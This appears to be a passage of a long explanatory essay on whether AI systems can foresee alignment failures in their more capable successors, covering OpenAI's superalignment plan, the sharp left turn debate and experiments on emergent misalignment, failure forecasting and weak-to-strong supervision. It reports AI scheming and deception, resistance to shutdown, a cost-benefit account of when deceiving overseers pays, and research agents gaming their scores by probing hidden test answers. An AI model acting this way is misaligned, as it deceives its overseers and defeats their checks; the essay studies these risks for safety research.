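# Can AIs anticipate alignment failures that appear only in more capable successors?

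## The plan to have each AI align the next, and the objection to it

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that its developers intend. Several AI developers expect to hand much of this work to AI systems, with each generation helping to align a more capable successor. Supporters of this bootstrapping plan argue that human researchers may not keep pace with machines that outperform them. The objection is that some alignment failures may appear only at a level of capability that the current system, the helper, has neither reached nor seen. Even an honest and well-aligned helper could then examine a dangerous successor, find nothing wrong and vouch for it.

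### Where human feedback runs out

The plan responds to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots usable. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely. The ratings are useful only while the raters can tell good work from bad. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives an example in *Superalignment* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. A model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, and a human rater who is asked whether the code contains a security backdoor doesn't know.

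Raters who all make the same mistake do more harm than raters who guess at random. Random guesses mostly add noise, but when raters share a mistake, training rewards whatever exploits it. Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022) describes a model that tampers with its development environment so that its code seems to perform better than it does. If the rater misses the tampering and gives a high score, training strengthens the habit of looking for tricks that raters miss.

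### OpenAI's superalignment plan

OpenAI published the best-known version of the plan, *Introducing Superalignment*, in July 2023. The company conceded that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It proposed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would carry out alignment research with little human direction. OpenAI would then run this researcher on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align stronger systems step by step. A new team under Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, was to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI pledged to the effort a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

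To align the first automated researcher, the team needed a training signal for tasks that people struggle to judge, which it hoped to get by having AI systems help the human judges. It also needed to validate the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Finally, it planned to test its methods by deliberately training some misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them.

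Leike explained the reasoning in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He argued that judging alignment research is easier than producing it. People are bad at finding bugs in code, but once an AI critic points to a bug, a person can usually confirm it. The person and the critic together can supervise a stronger model than the person could alone, and that model can help with even harder judgements.

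He also proposed a way to measure whether the critic reports the flaws it can detect. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in an answer and train the model to tell the flawed version from the original. They then ask the model for a critique and count how often it mentions the flaw. If it can detect many more flaws than it reports, the oversight is failing. A small gap suggests that the model reports most of the flaws it can detect, but is no evidence about flaws it can't detect.

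Leike expected the first automated researcher to work out "how to better align the next iteration of itself" rather than start directly on superintelligence. That iteration would then bring more brainpower to the next round. He told Filan that a system vastly smarter than people "introduces a whole lot of other problems", and that a solution for it would probably look quite different from present methods. His plan therefore did not require the first AI to already know how to align the last one.

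### From Agent N to Agent N+1

A notation from the UK's AI Security Institute makes the structure easier to see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, number AI systems in order of rising capability. Many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

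P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. An assessment of a system that will itself do alignment research therefore has to cover a further point: whether anyone will be able to judge that system's research well enough to trust the next assessment.

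The argument works like a mathematical induction. The base case is that Agent 0 is not scheming, which people have to establish for themselves. The inductive step is that a trustworthy Agent N is enough to produce a trustworthy Agent N+1. Bowkis and colleagues state the hope behind this step, which is that Agent N can do the extra research needed to align Agent N+1 if the capability gap stays small at every stage.

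The argument depends heavily on what "small" means. Two systems can score almost the same on every benchmark even though only the stronger one can, for example, tell a safety test from real use. If new kinds of failure appear at thresholds like that, smaller steps don't remove them, though they do mean that fewer new things happen at once.

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, had sketched a version of the plan a year before OpenAI's announcement. He imagined a company about a year away from AI that could transform the world economy, with six months to two years to prepare. The company would use its first reasonably safe systems to research how to build more powerful ones safely, and would have AI systems check one another's reasoning and internal states.

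In a companion essay, *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), Karnofsky named two problems with this proposal. The "lab mice" problem is that weak systems may not be able to show the behaviours researchers most need to study, such as skilled deception, much as mice are a poor guide to human medicine. The "first contact" problem would remain even if AI with human-like abilities proved safe, because nobody has any experience of minds far beyond the human level. Karnofsky feared that existing safety methods could fail "silently" at that stage, so that systems that had been honest would only appear honest. He still thought the approach worth pursuing, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

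Aschenbrenner expects the chain to run during an intelligence explosion, a period in which automation makes AI research much faster. He expects improved versions of current methods to work on "somewhat-superhuman" systems, and developers would then set millions of those systems to work on aligning their successors. He calls the technical problem solvable but finds the timetable frightening. The move from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI might take less than a year and include a decade's worth of changes in how AI systems work. One of his examples is the chain of thought, the English text in which models reason before they answer, which people can read for signs of bad intent. A later system that reasons entirely in internal states would leave no such text, so a safeguard that had worked for several generations would fail at the next.

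### Reception, and Leike's reply

On social media and LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the alignment debate, many critics praised OpenAI's commitment but doubted its plan. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) collected the responses in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* and added a long critique. Mowshowitz wrote that using A to align B, B to align C and C to align D was "a large game of telephone", in which flaws carry over and each aligner is weaker than the system it works on. If each step had an independent 95% chance of success, ten steps in a row would all succeed about 60% of the time.

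A second point in the critique is closer to the blind-spot objection. Mowshowitz predicted that an automated researcher would become superhuman at detecting future problems that resemble past ones but stay worse than people at detecting problems that don't. He added that some techniques work only while a system is capable enough to carry them out but not capable enough to get around them. Success with such a technique on one generation would then be poor evidence that it would work on a later one.

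Others were blunter. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the plan was not much better than hoping that the AI would figure it out, and wanted OpenAI to admit how hard it would be to tell whether it had succeeded. Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, objected to any plan that muddles through to one general AI and asks it to align a second. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of learning from human feedback, was less hostile. He doubted that methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, would scale indefinitely without major new ideas. But in comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, he saw little sign so far that their known weakness would matter in practice for "modestly superhuman" systems, which is roughly the range where the plan first needs these methods.

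Leike answered in the comments under Mowshowitz's article. He compared the plan to how programmers built the first compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine code. They wrote a minimal version by hand in machine code, then used it to compile the next version, which they could write mostly in the new language. On the game of telephone, he replied that if B merely invents a better technique, people can go back and retrain with that technique from the start, so later AIs need not inherit B's flaws. He also argued that if the smartest humans could solve the hard problem, an AI as smart as they are should be able to as well, and that if they couldn't, no plan that people carry out would succeed either. On this view, people have to align only "a thing about as smart as us".

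The retraining point is a good answer to the worry about accumulating flaws, provided someone can check that the new technique is better. The compiler analogy is weaker, because programmers usually notice a faulty compiler when they run it, and the critics dispute that a faulty successor would be as easy to notice. The comparison with the smartest humans shows that a human-level helper need be no worse than its makers, but they may share its blind spot. Leike also asked whether AI should not at least have an advantage in finding problems that people had trained it to plant. Perhaps it should, but someone has already thought of those problems, so finding them would not show that AI can anticipate unfamiliar failures.

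### The end of the team, and current practice

OpenAI's team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days later. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

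*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, and they described managers repeatedly refusing its requests for more chips. One said nobody had ever settled whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Leike said the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

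This is fair evidence about how well a voluntary pledge holds up when other projects want the same chips, but it is almost no evidence about whether bootstrapping could work, because the team broke up before it had an automated alignment researcher to test. The team's best-known experiment used ordinary language models as stand-ins to study weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the weaker model.

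Parts of the plan are now in use. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), Anthropic, where Leike leads alignment research, has built agents that design evaluations, probe new models for faults and run open-ended investigations of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AIs that researched remedies for ten alignment failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits. It warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

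### The objection in three premises

Those ten failures were ones that people had already described. The blind-spot objection concerns failures that nobody has described, and it rests on three premises:

1. Some failures appear only above the helper's level of capability.
2. The helper cannot foresee them from below.
3. Developers would not catch them in time once the successor exists.

The first premise is that some alignment failures appear only in more capable systems. Its most dramatic form is the sharp left turn, a hypothesised transition in which an AI's capabilities generalise to many new domains while its alignment does not, but milder forms would also support the objection. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement listed assumptions that might break down in stronger systems, including the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine their supervision during training. According to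 Transformer, Leike himself said in January 2026 that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models were not yet really superhuman.

A helper does not need to have experienced a failure to predict it. It might reason from theory, extrapolate a trend across smaller models, or build and study a small artificial example of the failure. People predict how bridges will behave before building them. The second premise therefore requires a failure that such methods would miss, which is more than the failure being new.

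By the time the third premise matters, the successor exists, and people can test it, keep it away from anything important and watch what it does. A failure that appears early under these conditions, before it does much harm, is only a setback for the developer. The objection depends on a failure that stays hidden until the damage is done or until people can no longer correct it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks the safe feedback that lets other sciences recover from their mistakes.

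All three premises have to be true of the same failure. A new failure that the helper predicts does not support the objection, and neither does an unpredicted one that shows up early in testing. The risk at a single step in the chain is the probability that such a failure exists, times the probability that the helper misses it if it exists, times the probability that later checks miss it too. Bringing any of these close to zero makes that step safe from this danger. But the risk builds up over many steps, because one missed failure at any step is enough to defeat the plan.

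Two other worries about automated alignment research are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, the helper is scheming and sabotages the work, for instance by recommending a training method it knows is flawed. Better monitoring of the helper would reduce that risk. In the second, the helper and its human colleagues fail to find a way to align the successor and know that they have failed. Developers can then stop, if they are willing to. If the helper instead has a blind spot, even a perfect lie detector would find nothing, because the helper believes its own report, and nobody sees a reason to stop, because the report is favourable.

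## Do some failures appear only at higher capability?

The fullest argument for the first premise comes from Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about alignment. They expect alignment to look easy for a while, then fail around when AI becomes powerful enough for the failure to be fatal.

### The sharp left turn

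Soares (2022) claims in *A central AI alignment problem* that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. In this view, a simple logical structure underlies these lessons, as arithmetic underlies every fact about adding up bags of apples. Soares therefore treats general competence as an attractor, meaning that once training has pushed a system far enough towards it, the system will move the rest of the way and become good at fields it wasn't trained in.

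Skilled thinking can serve almost any aim, and no such attractor pulls an AI's goals towards those of its developers. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) attributes the difference to feedback. A false belief leads to false predictions, which training corrects, but a goal that fits all the training cases and goes wrong only elsewhere produces no error for training to correct.

Soares expects that when capabilities start to generalise far, alignment will not generalise with them, and that the new capabilities will damage the alignment that was there before. For example, a system that plans poorly may learn to accept shutdown by reflex. Once it plans well, it can work out that shutdown would interfere with almost any goal it has, and it stops accepting shutdown.

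His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. The apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about fitness. Humans can, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception. Yet their skills took them to the Moon, although their ancestors were never selected for skill at rocket engineering.

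Soares also imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations to pursue objectives that operators describe in English. The systems let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and they learn not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They handle moral dilemmas as well as any other question, and the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its training not to assume that bad situations are unlikely still works, because that training taught it to think accurately. But its shutdown training fails, and it starts to deceive its operators when deception is useful. An AI helper at OpenMind would have seen the same reassuring results as the human staff.

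Soares therefore predicts that AIs will do increasingly well on measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. He admits that this view is inconvenient to test. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he can't specify those thresholds in advance. This is a weakness, because if good behaviour in today's models isn't evidence against the theory, it can't be evidence for it either, and the case has to rest on the mechanism.

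In item 13 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky tries to estimate how many problems would stay hidden. He considers an AI that deceives its programmers by looking more aligned than it is. If this problem falls in the middle of the order in which the problems of superintelligence appear, which he assumes for lack of better information, about half of them would appear only after it. The estimate is only as good as that assumption, but item 14 gives a firmer reason to expect late problems. An AI can't seriously consider overpowering its makers until it has that option.

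Yudkowsky adds in item 15 that a fast gain in capability may break many assumptions at once. He uses human history as an example. Farming began some 40,000 years into what he counts as a 50,000-year takeoff, and even then human behaviour did not immediately separate from genetic fitness. Contraception and much other technology came later, in one burst.

### How much of this the objection needs

Four researchers at Google DeepMind split the scenario into parts. Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, list three main claims (Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna):

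1. An AI's capabilities generalise to many domains.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before fail during this transition.
3. People cannot prevent the transition or align the system, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and make too little progress.

Two further claims are optional: that capabilities in different domains all generalise together, and that they do so in an abrupt jump.

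The blind-spot objection requires only a modest version of the second claim, in which at least one dangerous failure gets past techniques that used to work. It requires neither optional claim, since a single new skill might be enough to produce such a failure. The third claim concerns whether people could still respond, which is separate from whether the failure exists. One of the four later doubted the strong form of the second claim, thinking that techniques might fail to catch a deceptive system, but usually not because they were fundamentally inadequate for more capable AI.

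In a sequel, the group examined the approach it considered most promising, in which developers align a model before the transition and rely on it to preserve its own goals. Developers would look for a model that acquires good goals before it understands that it is an AI in training, and would start again if they found bad goals or early signs of deception. A model with good goals has a reason to keep them, because a later version with different goals would not do what the model now cares about. It could therefore avoid new ways of thinking that it expects to corrupt it. If this works, the model could stay aligned even though existing techniques fail.

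A model may be unable to reflect on its goals until it has the general abilities that the transition brings. The researchers thought some reflection would come earlier, since even people who plan badly can guess that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. A commenter raised a problem that seems harder. The model may keep the same goals and still go wrong, because goals that matched people's wishes in familiar situations stop matching them once it has new options. A helper could then correctly conclude that the successor's goals had not changed and still miss the failure.

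### Is there a leap at all?

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires alignment to survive a drastic shift from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training and correcting systems as intelligence gradually rises. He also does not expect an AI to hide its abilities until it is strong enough to strike, because training constantly favours systems that do impressive things. He expects that before any system can develop nanotechnology, others will have done something slightly less impressive, which would give people a chance to see milder forms of the same problems first.

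In response to item 13, Christiano points out that researchers can study deceptive AI in advance. If they fail to solve deception, they have already lost and the later problems hardly matter, but if they solve it, they can go on to study those problems. This answers the claim that deception makes alignment hopeless well. But an honest successor only makes later problems easier to see once they exist. They still don't appear a generation earlier, when the helper could have studied them.

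Christiano also thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because developers shape training on purpose. He thinks that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, people would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. The process would plausibly break down, he says, at a level "very far beyond current human abilities". He therefore accepts much of the first premise, but expects the new failures to be much further off than Soares does, perhaps far enough for several generations of helpers to do useful work first.

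Soares answered the argument for gradual correction in a follow-up essay. Each step of training might make a system slightly more capable and better behaved, but only if the gains in capability come from training. Soares expects many to come from elsewhere, just as most of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. The DeepMind researchers suggest this could happen, for example, if an AI builds up knowledge outside the training process in documents it writes to itself, so that training on human feedback would never have shaped that knowledge.

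### What human evolution can tell us

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two prominent optimists, reject the evolution analogy. Pope attributes the sudden rise of humans to the fact that nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the genes. Human culture then began to pass some of that learning on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't throw away learning on this scale, so he argues that they can't produce a comparable jump by starting to preserve it.

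Pope also denies that modern humans are like an AI that goes wrong outside its training. Brains learn throughout life, so a person who grows up with ice cream has had different training from one who grew up without it. He thinks AI could advance quickly by doing AI research or by seeking out new training data, but he expects most alignment techniques to keep working after such advances with ordinary engineering. The exceptions are tools that depend on the details of a model's internal structure.

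This is a strong objection to inferring a sudden jump from human history. It is weaker against the argument about goals, which depends on whether training corrects a wrong goal as reliably as a wrong belief. The optimists' other reply to that argument is that alignment generalises further than capabilities, because it is easier to know what people want than to know how to achieve it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, attributes this reply to Pope and Beren Millidge. Byrnes gives himself as an example. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against it. An AI could likewise learn preferences about things it can't yet do.

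Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and offers a story instead. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago, intending them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, and tests them in Africa as it was then. When she returns today, she finds video games, Coca-Cola and drugs that suppress the hunger she installed. Ev is an intelligent designer who tested her work, so much of Pope's complaint about evolution doesn't apply to her. She is surprised because humans kept creating situations that her tests had not included.

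Byrnes thinks the important transition is to AI that can generate ideas, select the good ones without help from people or outside checks, and build on them indefinitely. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month can do this with pen and paper. Byrnes wrote that no public model could do it to any significant degree. AI systems that prove theorems can test their ideas with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but Byrnes points out that fields such as law, philosophy and alignment have no such check.

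He concludes that the optimists are right about AI that people supervise closely, but that it is much less safe to assume the same of AI that works open-endedly by itself. He therefore thinks plans for automated alignment research make a chicken-and-egg error, because an AI that could fully replace human alignment researchers would already have made the dangerous transition. If he is right, the most serious new failure might arrive with the first AI capable of this research, before any such AI could warn of it. Later steps could be easier in one respect, because the AIs helping with them would have experience of the transition.

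### Can an aligned Agent N carry alignment forward?

By late 2025, the dispute had shifted to the evidence from current models. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, considers most of them "pretty well aligned", but Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems. People can still read and judge a model's work. The misaligned personas that training has brought out so far are easy to detect and often state their bad intentions in their chain of thought.

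Hubinger gives a reason to expect worse personas in more capable models. A weak model that tries to act as it imagines a misaligned superintelligence would does so badly, so training selects against that persona. A more capable model can do it well, so the same training may start to favour the persona. His greatest concern is training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which reward acquiring resources and influence. He had put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20–25% in early 2024, and he thought developers had still barely begun it.

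He has become less worried about misalignment that arises merely from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He has lowered his estimate of the chance that it causes a catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%, because models have grown a great deal without the problem appearing.

One commenter defended the bootstrapping plan, arguing that Agent N+1 will be less capable than Agent N for most of its training, so developers can set its values early and preserve them as it improves. The commenter offered Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, as proof of the base case. For the inductive step, they cited an experiment in which people and an AI assistant did better together than either did alone.

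Others doubted that the experiment shows much, because people and AI at the time had complementary skills. On one test, people had five minutes for a story that takes at least fifteen minutes to read, while the AI had the whole story but understood it less well. The advantage of complementary skills may disappear once the AI is better at everything. The base case is also disputed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AIs seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, and much alignment research consists of such tasks.

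Hubinger called the commenter's proposal the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance of working. But he worried that progress is exponential, so the gap between each model and its successor may keep growing. Another participant replied that this depends on how capability is measured. The length of task that models can complete grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly, as do ratings based on how often one model beats another. None of these measures shows how hard it will be for Agent N to supervise Agent N+1.

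The commenter's point about early training is useful against failures that begin early, but the failures in question begin in the last part of training, after N+1 has become more capable than N. Values set earlier would have to hold up once N+1 has options and ideas that N never had.

### Smooth skills and sudden failures

Even if every capability improves smoothly, some failures can appear suddenly. Suppose a misaligned model would gain G from deceiving its overseers and lose L if they caught it. If it succeeds with probability q, deception pays on average only when

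qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L / (G + L).

If L is nine times G, the threshold is 0.9. A model that calculates perfectly will not attempt deception at q = 0.5 or q = 0.89, but will attempt it at every opportunity at q = 0.91. A small increase in skill can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

Real models misjudge their chances, so some will try too early and fail. This is a large part of why continuity arguments like Christiano's are persuasive, and Hubinger reports that some present personas try to hide their misalignment and are not very good at it. But we get this warning because the models have poor judgement, which is likely to improve along with their other capabilities.

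A missing skill can have a similar effect. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three requirements for strategic deception: understanding one's own situation, choosing actions for their consequences, and representing what others believe. A model with two of them may seem harmless until it acquires the third. According to the paper, it is established that models can deceive strategically, so some models already meet all three requirements.

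The limits of human overseers can also create a threshold. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike writes that much alignment work relies on people being able to read and understand what models produce. A slight improvement in a model might be enough to make its outputs too hard for people to check.

### Emergent misalignment and model size

Some experimental evidence supports a threshold of this kind. In 2025 researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly hostile after they trained it to write insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that follows from training on narrowly flawed data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

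Researchers trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. Another AI scored the completions for alignment. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of the insecure code from the damage that any further training might do. In completing a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

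Only 2 of the 12 models showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the severity of the effect was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45% of the variation.

The correlation depends largely on a few big models, and GPT-4o's size is an estimate from outside OpenAI. The 200-billion-parameter threshold also applies only to training on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned on the same test, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. They also cite earlier work in which medical data misaligned a 32-billion-parameter model in about 42% of cases, but a related 8-billion-parameter model in no more than 9%.

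Stopping training early usually worked for the code-trained models, because they tended to learn to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed broad misalignment, stopping early avoided it completely and kept at least 90% of the new skill. The other two runs kept 75% and 87%. With the medical data, stopping early never removed the misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. This is less surprising, because reckless advice to patients is already close to the harmful behaviour that the test measures.

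These results support a mild form of the first premise. Someone who had trained only the smaller models on insecure code could easily have concluded that such training doesn't harm alignment, and would have been wrong about the larger models. Whether they could have predicted the difference is a separate question.

But this was not a sharp left turn, because the models did not suddenly become competent in many new fields. They became misaligned because researchers trained them on flawed data, though smaller models trained on the same data did not. An ordinary test also revealed the misbehaviour, and developers could usually prevent it by stopping training sooner. The study shows that a failure can depend on scale. The case for the more dangerous kind of failure, which arises from new capabilities and defeats the methods that worked before, still rests mainly on argument.

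## Can a weaker model foresee what a stronger one will do?

The second premise of the blind-spot objection is that a helper can't use weaker models to predict failures that appear only in more capable ones. This premise might be false even if such failures exist.

A weaker model could deal with a successor's failures in three ways, some much harder than others. It could predict whether a known failure, such as flattering users, will occur in a particular model. It could supervise the successor well enough to make it behave, without predicting anything. Or it could describe a kind of failure that nobody has seen. Experiments in 2026 tested the first two, but there is much less evidence about the third.

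### Forecasting known failures

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can predict what a training run will do to a model before it happens. Each question in the benchmark specifies a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception, resisting shutdown or sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The forecaster estimates the probability that training the model on the data will make the failure clearly more common. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

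The researchers trained the models to see which failures emerged. Ten of the 32 datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one fault in one field, such as business advice that applauds bad ideas. Six contain ordinary factual questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data, and most of them have bad examples mixed in. After training, each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, 20 times each. Every question had exactly one misaligned answer. A failure counted as emerging if the model chose misaligned answers significantly more often than before training, and if the increase was larger than harmless factual data usually causes in that model.

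Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and used only the 12 weaker ones to train forecasters. They also held out some of the datasets. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions, or about 22%.

Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick at random one case in which the failure emerged and one in which it didn't. Ignoring ties,

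AUROC = P(the forecast for the first case is higher than the forecast for the second).

A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Frontier models did badly when given only the question and a sample of the data, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65. On a version of the test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%. The researchers also asked the target models to forecast how training would change them, in case a model has information about itself that other models lack. These self-forecasts scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance. The target models were weaker than the other forecasters, though, so they may just be bad at forecasting in general.

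A forecaster that split the problem into parts did much better. It used four numbers, all available before the target model's training:

- α, how often this failure mode emerged when the researchers trained the weaker models
- γ, how consistently the data pushes a model towards this particular failure
- B, the highest such score the data gets for any failure mode, which serves as a measure of its general push towards misbehaviour
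- b, how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answer

To get γ and B, a GPT-5 agent searched the dataset and wrote a report on its harmful patterns, and a model then scored the report for each failure mode. A logistic regression, fitted to the results from the weaker models, turned the four numbers into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b.

This forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced questions. Its mean squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for answering 22% to every question, so the forecasts were useful but far from precise.

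The regression also did better than extrapolation from weaker models. It beat a simple majority vote of weaker models trained on the same data, and it beat frontier models even when the researchers told them how those weaker models had turned out. The jump to more capable models didn't seem to make its predictions worse, since its AUROC was still about 0.80 when the researchers chose the held-out models and datasets at random.

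This result is encouraging for the bootstrapping plan, but the reason for it is less so. The regression relied almost entirely on B, which describes the data and not the target model. The only number that described the target, b, had an AUROC of 0.410 when used alone. The method therefore works as long as weak and strong models react to bad data in much the same way. The blind-spot objection concerns cases where they react differently, as they did to insecure code.

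The forecasters also had an advantage that a helper would lack, because GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.1 and the other targets. A helper would be less capable than its successor, so the data's effects might depend on abilities the helper doesn't have. It might still notice an obvious push towards deception, but it could miss a pattern that only its successor would pick up.

The training runs were also small. Each used about 1,000 examples of fixed questions and answers, which are very different from the long real-world tasks that worry Hubinger most. Multiple-choice answers are an imperfect guide to behaviour. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error.

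For the second premise, though, the most important limit is that every failure mode already had a name, a definition and 200 test questions, ten of which the forecasters saw. Chen and colleagues propose withholding some failure modes while training the forecaster, then checking whether it still flags the data that causes them. The forecaster would be predicting that something will go wrong without knowing what, and B seems well suited to this. Such a warning could be enough to make a developer change the data or delay a training run.

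But the failures would be withheld only from the regression. The language model that reads the data would presumably have learned about deception and sycophancy in its own training. To test foresight properly, researchers would need a language model whose training data didn't cover the failure, and ideally a failure that weaker models don't show.

### Supervising a stronger model without a forecast

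A helper that can't predict its successor's mistakes may still be able to train it well. In the superalignment team's 2023 experiment on weak-to-strong generalization, Collin Burns and colleagues trained larger models on small models' labels, errors included. The larger models often did better than their teachers, and the researchers measured the improvement as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

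PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score the strong model reaches if it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The PGR is then 15/30, or 0.5. At 0 the student is no better than its teacher, and at 1 the teacher's errors have cost it nothing.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the real problem might be harder for two reasons. A superhuman model may easily imitate human errors because it will have learned from so much human text, whereas a small model's errors may have been harder for their student models to copy. The student models' training data also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, so the labels only had to bring out what the models had already learned. Such examples may not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

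By 2026, AI systems were improving these methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

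Some of the agents' methods use the strong student's knowledge to filter the teacher's labels. One, which reached 0.75, uses the student's internal representations to find similar examples and checks whether they have the same label. A label that differs from those of similar examples is more likely to be wrong. The method trains only on the half of the labels that match best, so nobody has to know in advance which mistakes the teacher will make.

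The methods did not always work elsewhere. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best helped with mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the cause was their simple way of extracting the model's preferences.

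Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score. That score also makes the problem a limited test of the second premise. The agents got each attempt's score from a server that held the correct answers. No one can write correct answers for a failure that hasn't been recognised, so the PGR can't be calculated.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted, although the researchers had tried hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating. In mathematics, the agents noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, and in coding they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also worked out some hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The failure to predict these tricks is a small example of what the second premise describes, except that the forecasters were human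 and found out soon afterwards.

### What the word "well-characterized" leaves out

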